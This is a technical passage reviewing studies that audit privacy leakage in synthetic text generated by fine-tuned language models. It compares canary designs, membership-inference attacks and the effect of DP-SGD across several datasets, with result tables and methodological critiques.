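The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the trainer computes each record's gradient, the change to the weights that would make that record more probable. The trainer shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one record can change the weights, then adds the gradients together with random noise that partly hides each record's contribution. The trained model can generate any amount of text without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the text depends on the private records only through the model.

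Meeus and colleagues repeated part of their baseline experiment with DP-SGD at ε = 8. These are the AUCs of the bigram attack:

| Dataset | Without differential privacy | With ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.620 | 0.48 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.654 | 0.52 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.534 | 0.49 |

The values in the last column are all within about one standard error of 0.5, so the attack did no better than guessing. The protection didn't make the synthetic film reviews noticeably less useful. A classifier trained on the protected reviews was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% for one trained on unprotected synthetic reviews.

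Meeus and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is a strong defence. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the protection they observed, because at ε = 8 an attack could still reach an AUC above 0.999 even on a record that occurs once, and these canaries occurred 12 times. Clipping and noise stopped this attack in practice, but the guarantee gives little assurance that they would stop a better one.

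The test was also easier to pass than it could have been, because it used weak canaries, with a perplexity of 250 and natural labels. With these canaries, there was almost no leakage on SNLI for the noise to remove. Real-record canaries had reached 0.741 on SST-2 and 0.718 on SNLI without protection.

### A second language model as the attacker

In their Enron experiment, Mitchell and colleagues at Google replaced the bigram model with a full language model, because a canary's influence may be too diffuse for word-pair counts to detect. Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, generated the synthetic emails. Ten copies of each of the 3,000 member canaries made up 6.4% of its training data.

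To attack the release, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma3 12B on the 100,000 synthetic emails for five epochs. A canary's score is its log-probability under this attack model minus its log-probability under the original Gemma3 12B.

To create the fully generated canaries, which they prefer, they asked Gemma to write a realistic internal email for a large American energy company around the year 2000 and sampled its output at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. At 0.8, the output is a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email starts sensibly but drifts into phrases like "sinking ships next to Five Finger wharf". At 3, the output is mostly a jumble of words and writing systems.

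The table shows the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Guessing would catch 1%.

| Canary | Bigram, 10 copies | Attack model, 10 copies | Bigram, 3 copies | Attack model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | not run | not run |
| Hybrids | 1.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Model-written, temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
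| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not run | not run |

With ten copies, the best canaries give a lower bound on ε of ln(32.7), or about 3.5. This is steadier than the figure from the film reviews, because it rests on 30 false positives (1% of 3,000 non-members) instead of five. With three copies, even the attack model had little success.

The attack model could also recover text. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, it completed the next ten correctly, or nearly so, more often for members than for non-members. Releasing synthetic text can therefore help someone who knows part of a record guess the rest.

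The comparison exaggerates the language model's advantage over the bigram model, because only the attack model's score includes a subtraction that corrects for how ordinary each canary is. The Canary's Echo acknowledges that reference models should strengthen both attacks but does not test this, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain.

They left out the reference models partly because of the compute required. They estimate that fine-tuning one 12-billion-parameter model took 128 chip-hours and generating a synthetic corpus took 800. Four reference models, each with its own corpus, would need about 3,700 chip-hours, compared with 128 for a single attack model.

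The paper's pseudo-code for the audit most likely contains a mistake. It fine-tunes the attack model on the member canaries as well as the synthetic emails, which would make the audit circular because the attack model would be trained on the very records it is meant to detect. The paper's text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, and the results support the text. Fine-tuning on ten copies of the temperature-2 canaries made the first model's membership scores perfect. If the attack model had trained on the three-copy canaries for five epochs, it would have processed each one 15 times and should have detected far more than 2.4% of them.

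Mitchell and colleagues also tested their canaries under DP-SGD, but they audited the fine-tuned model rather than text generated from it. They used the one-billion-parameter Gemma3, planted each canary once, and added noise with a standard deviation of only 1/256 of the gradient limit. They report results as μ. An attack with μ = 1 is as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are 1 apart. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often an email enters training, and either value would allow near-certain identification.

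Even so, canaries made of real emails, hybrids or random tokens stayed below a μ of 1.35, the level at which an attack correctly identifies 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only model-written canaries exceeded it. An auditor who had used the older designs might have approved a model with almost no formal protection. The ε = 8 test of synthetic text could also have missed leakage, since Meeus and colleagues used weak canaries and the bigram attack. Mitchell and colleagues did not run their attack model on text from a model with differential privacy, so their work does not show whether a stronger attack would find leakage there.

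### Real records that occur once

Sun and colleagues tested real records, each inserted once, in four datasets of 604 to 5,102 texts: posts about drug side effects, financial news, European Union legislation and hospital discharge summaries. They selected 19 to 71 unusual records from each dataset, mostly those whose embeddings lie furthest from the dataset's average. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B 100 times per setting. About half of the training sets contained one of the unusual records, and the rest contained none.

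The table gives AUCs for text generated without differential privacy. The second column is for the best of 32 signals, chosen after seeing the answers. The third is for all 32 combined, tested only on records that the combination was not trained on. The last is for the attack from *The Canary's Echo*, using whichever of its four versions did best.

| Dataset | Best of 32 signals | Cross-validated combination | Canary's Echo attack |
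|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Financial news | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| EU legislation | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The cross-validated figures are the fairest guide to what a real attacker could achieve, although each is still the best result from three levels of attacker knowledge. They show substantial leakage on three datasets, where they are higher than the older attack's figures even though that attack had the benefit of hindsight. The older attack did much better on side-effect posts with rare combinations of labels, where it reached 0.80.

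Sun and colleagues point out that their best AUC of 0.83, for records inserted once, is higher than the 0.62 to 0.77 that Meeus and colleagues reported for canaries inserted 12 to 16 times. However, Sun and colleagues calibrated the noise in their private runs for ten passes through the data. If the unprotected runs were equally long, the model saw each record ten times, about as often as the model in *The Canary's Echo* saw each canary. Their datasets were also much smaller, so each record made up a larger share of the training data. The results show that a record that occurs once in the dataset can leak after this kind of training, but not that a single pass is enough.

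Unusual records were easier to detect than ordinary ones in some tests but not in others. On the EU legislation, Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds directly by pooling them and scoring them against the same non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack caught 50% of the unusual members and 12% of the randomly chosen ones. When they tested the two groups separately on side-effect posts and discharge summaries, the unusual records were slightly harder to detect than the random ones.

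Under DP-SGD, with ε between 0.5 and 4, the best of 32 signals reached AUCs of 0.52 to 0.65. Chance alone could produce most of this apparent leakage, though Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that some leakage remains at every privacy level. With about 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of a single useless signal would typically fall between 0.39 and 0.61, and the best of 32 independent useless signals would average about 0.62. Many of the 32 measure nearly the same thing, so the true chance level is lower than 0.62, but still well above 0.5. The published confidence intervals can't rule this out, because they reflect only which non-members were drawn, not the variation between training runs.

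The 48 cross-validated results under DP-SGD average 0.51. All but two lie between 0.43 and 0.58, and the exceptions, 0.63 and 0.64, both come from the financial news at ε = 4. These results don't rule out some leakage, because a combination of 32 signals is hard to fit with so few members. But they agree with the finding at ε = 8 that differential privacy removes most or all of what current attacks can detect.

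Sun and colleagues also report that, under differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounts for about 40% of the remaining leakage. Noise alone could produce this concentration, so it is not evidence that a few people bear most of the risk. They measure each record's leakage as the difference between its average score as a member and as a non-member, and add up the positive differences. If these differences were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth would account for about 44% of the total. Noise would also explain why the most exposed records changed from one release to the next.

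### Auditing without planted records

*Phantoms and Disclosures*, also from Google, describes an audit that needs neither canaries nor reference models. The auditor randomly splits the private records into a training half and a held-out half, generates synthetic text from the training half, and searches that text for details that appear in exactly one record.

One test used 55,940 fictitious financial documents and a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Gemma model. The synthetic text contained 763 pieces of personal information, such as contact details and identification numbers, that matched the records. Of these, 492 matched training records and 271 matched held-out records. The held-out matches cannot have leaked in fine-tuning, because the model was not fine-tuned on those records. The training and held-out sets were the same size, so about 271 of the training matches would also be coincidences.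 Fine-tuning on the records therefore explains roughly 221 matches, less than a third of the total.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on ε here. When records are split evenly between training and held-out halves, a guarantee of ε means that training matches should outnumber held-out matches by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from chance. The observed ratio of 1.8 implies an ε of at least 0.6, or at least 0.36 after allowing for chance. A second test on the same data flagged records whose phrases of 11 to 20 words reappeared in the synthetic text. It gave a lower bound of 3.24, which corresponds to at least 25 flagged training records for every flagged held-out record.

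With DP-SGD at ε = 10, only 26 pieces of personal information matched, 15 from training records and 11 from held-out ones. That difference could easily be chance, and a person could inspect all 26 matches one by one.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* also compares its phrase-matching attack with the bigram attack on hybrid canaries. For text from models fine-tuned without differential privacy, the AUCs were:

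| Dataset | Phrase matching on real records | Bigram attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (financial documents) | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Panorama (posts and profiles of invented people) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Panorama+ (structured personal details of the same people) | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Each attack outperformed the other where the other did no better than chance, except on Panorama, where both were weak. The comparison may understate the bigram attack's strength, because the description of the baseline does not mention repeating the canaries. If each canary occurred only once, we would expect results close to 0.5, based on the original experiments.

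The AUC of 0.56 on Panorama+ is also hard to interpret, because the bigram attack had the same AUC when the model was trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10, which should have reduced real leakage. If both runs used the same split of canaries into members and non-members, a chance difference between the two groups could have produced both results.

The best attack also depends on how the synthetic text is made. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote each record, with instructions to leave out personal information and not copy exact sentences. Each synthetic text had a single source, so comparing whole texts worked well, unlike in *The Canary's Echo*. On the 5% of New York Times reader comments least like the others, embedding similarity reached an AUC of 0.93, while the bigram attack on canaries reached 0.51. Despite the instructions, 121 personal details from a set of job postings appeared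 in the rewritten text, 116 from postings that the model had rewritten and five from held-out postings.
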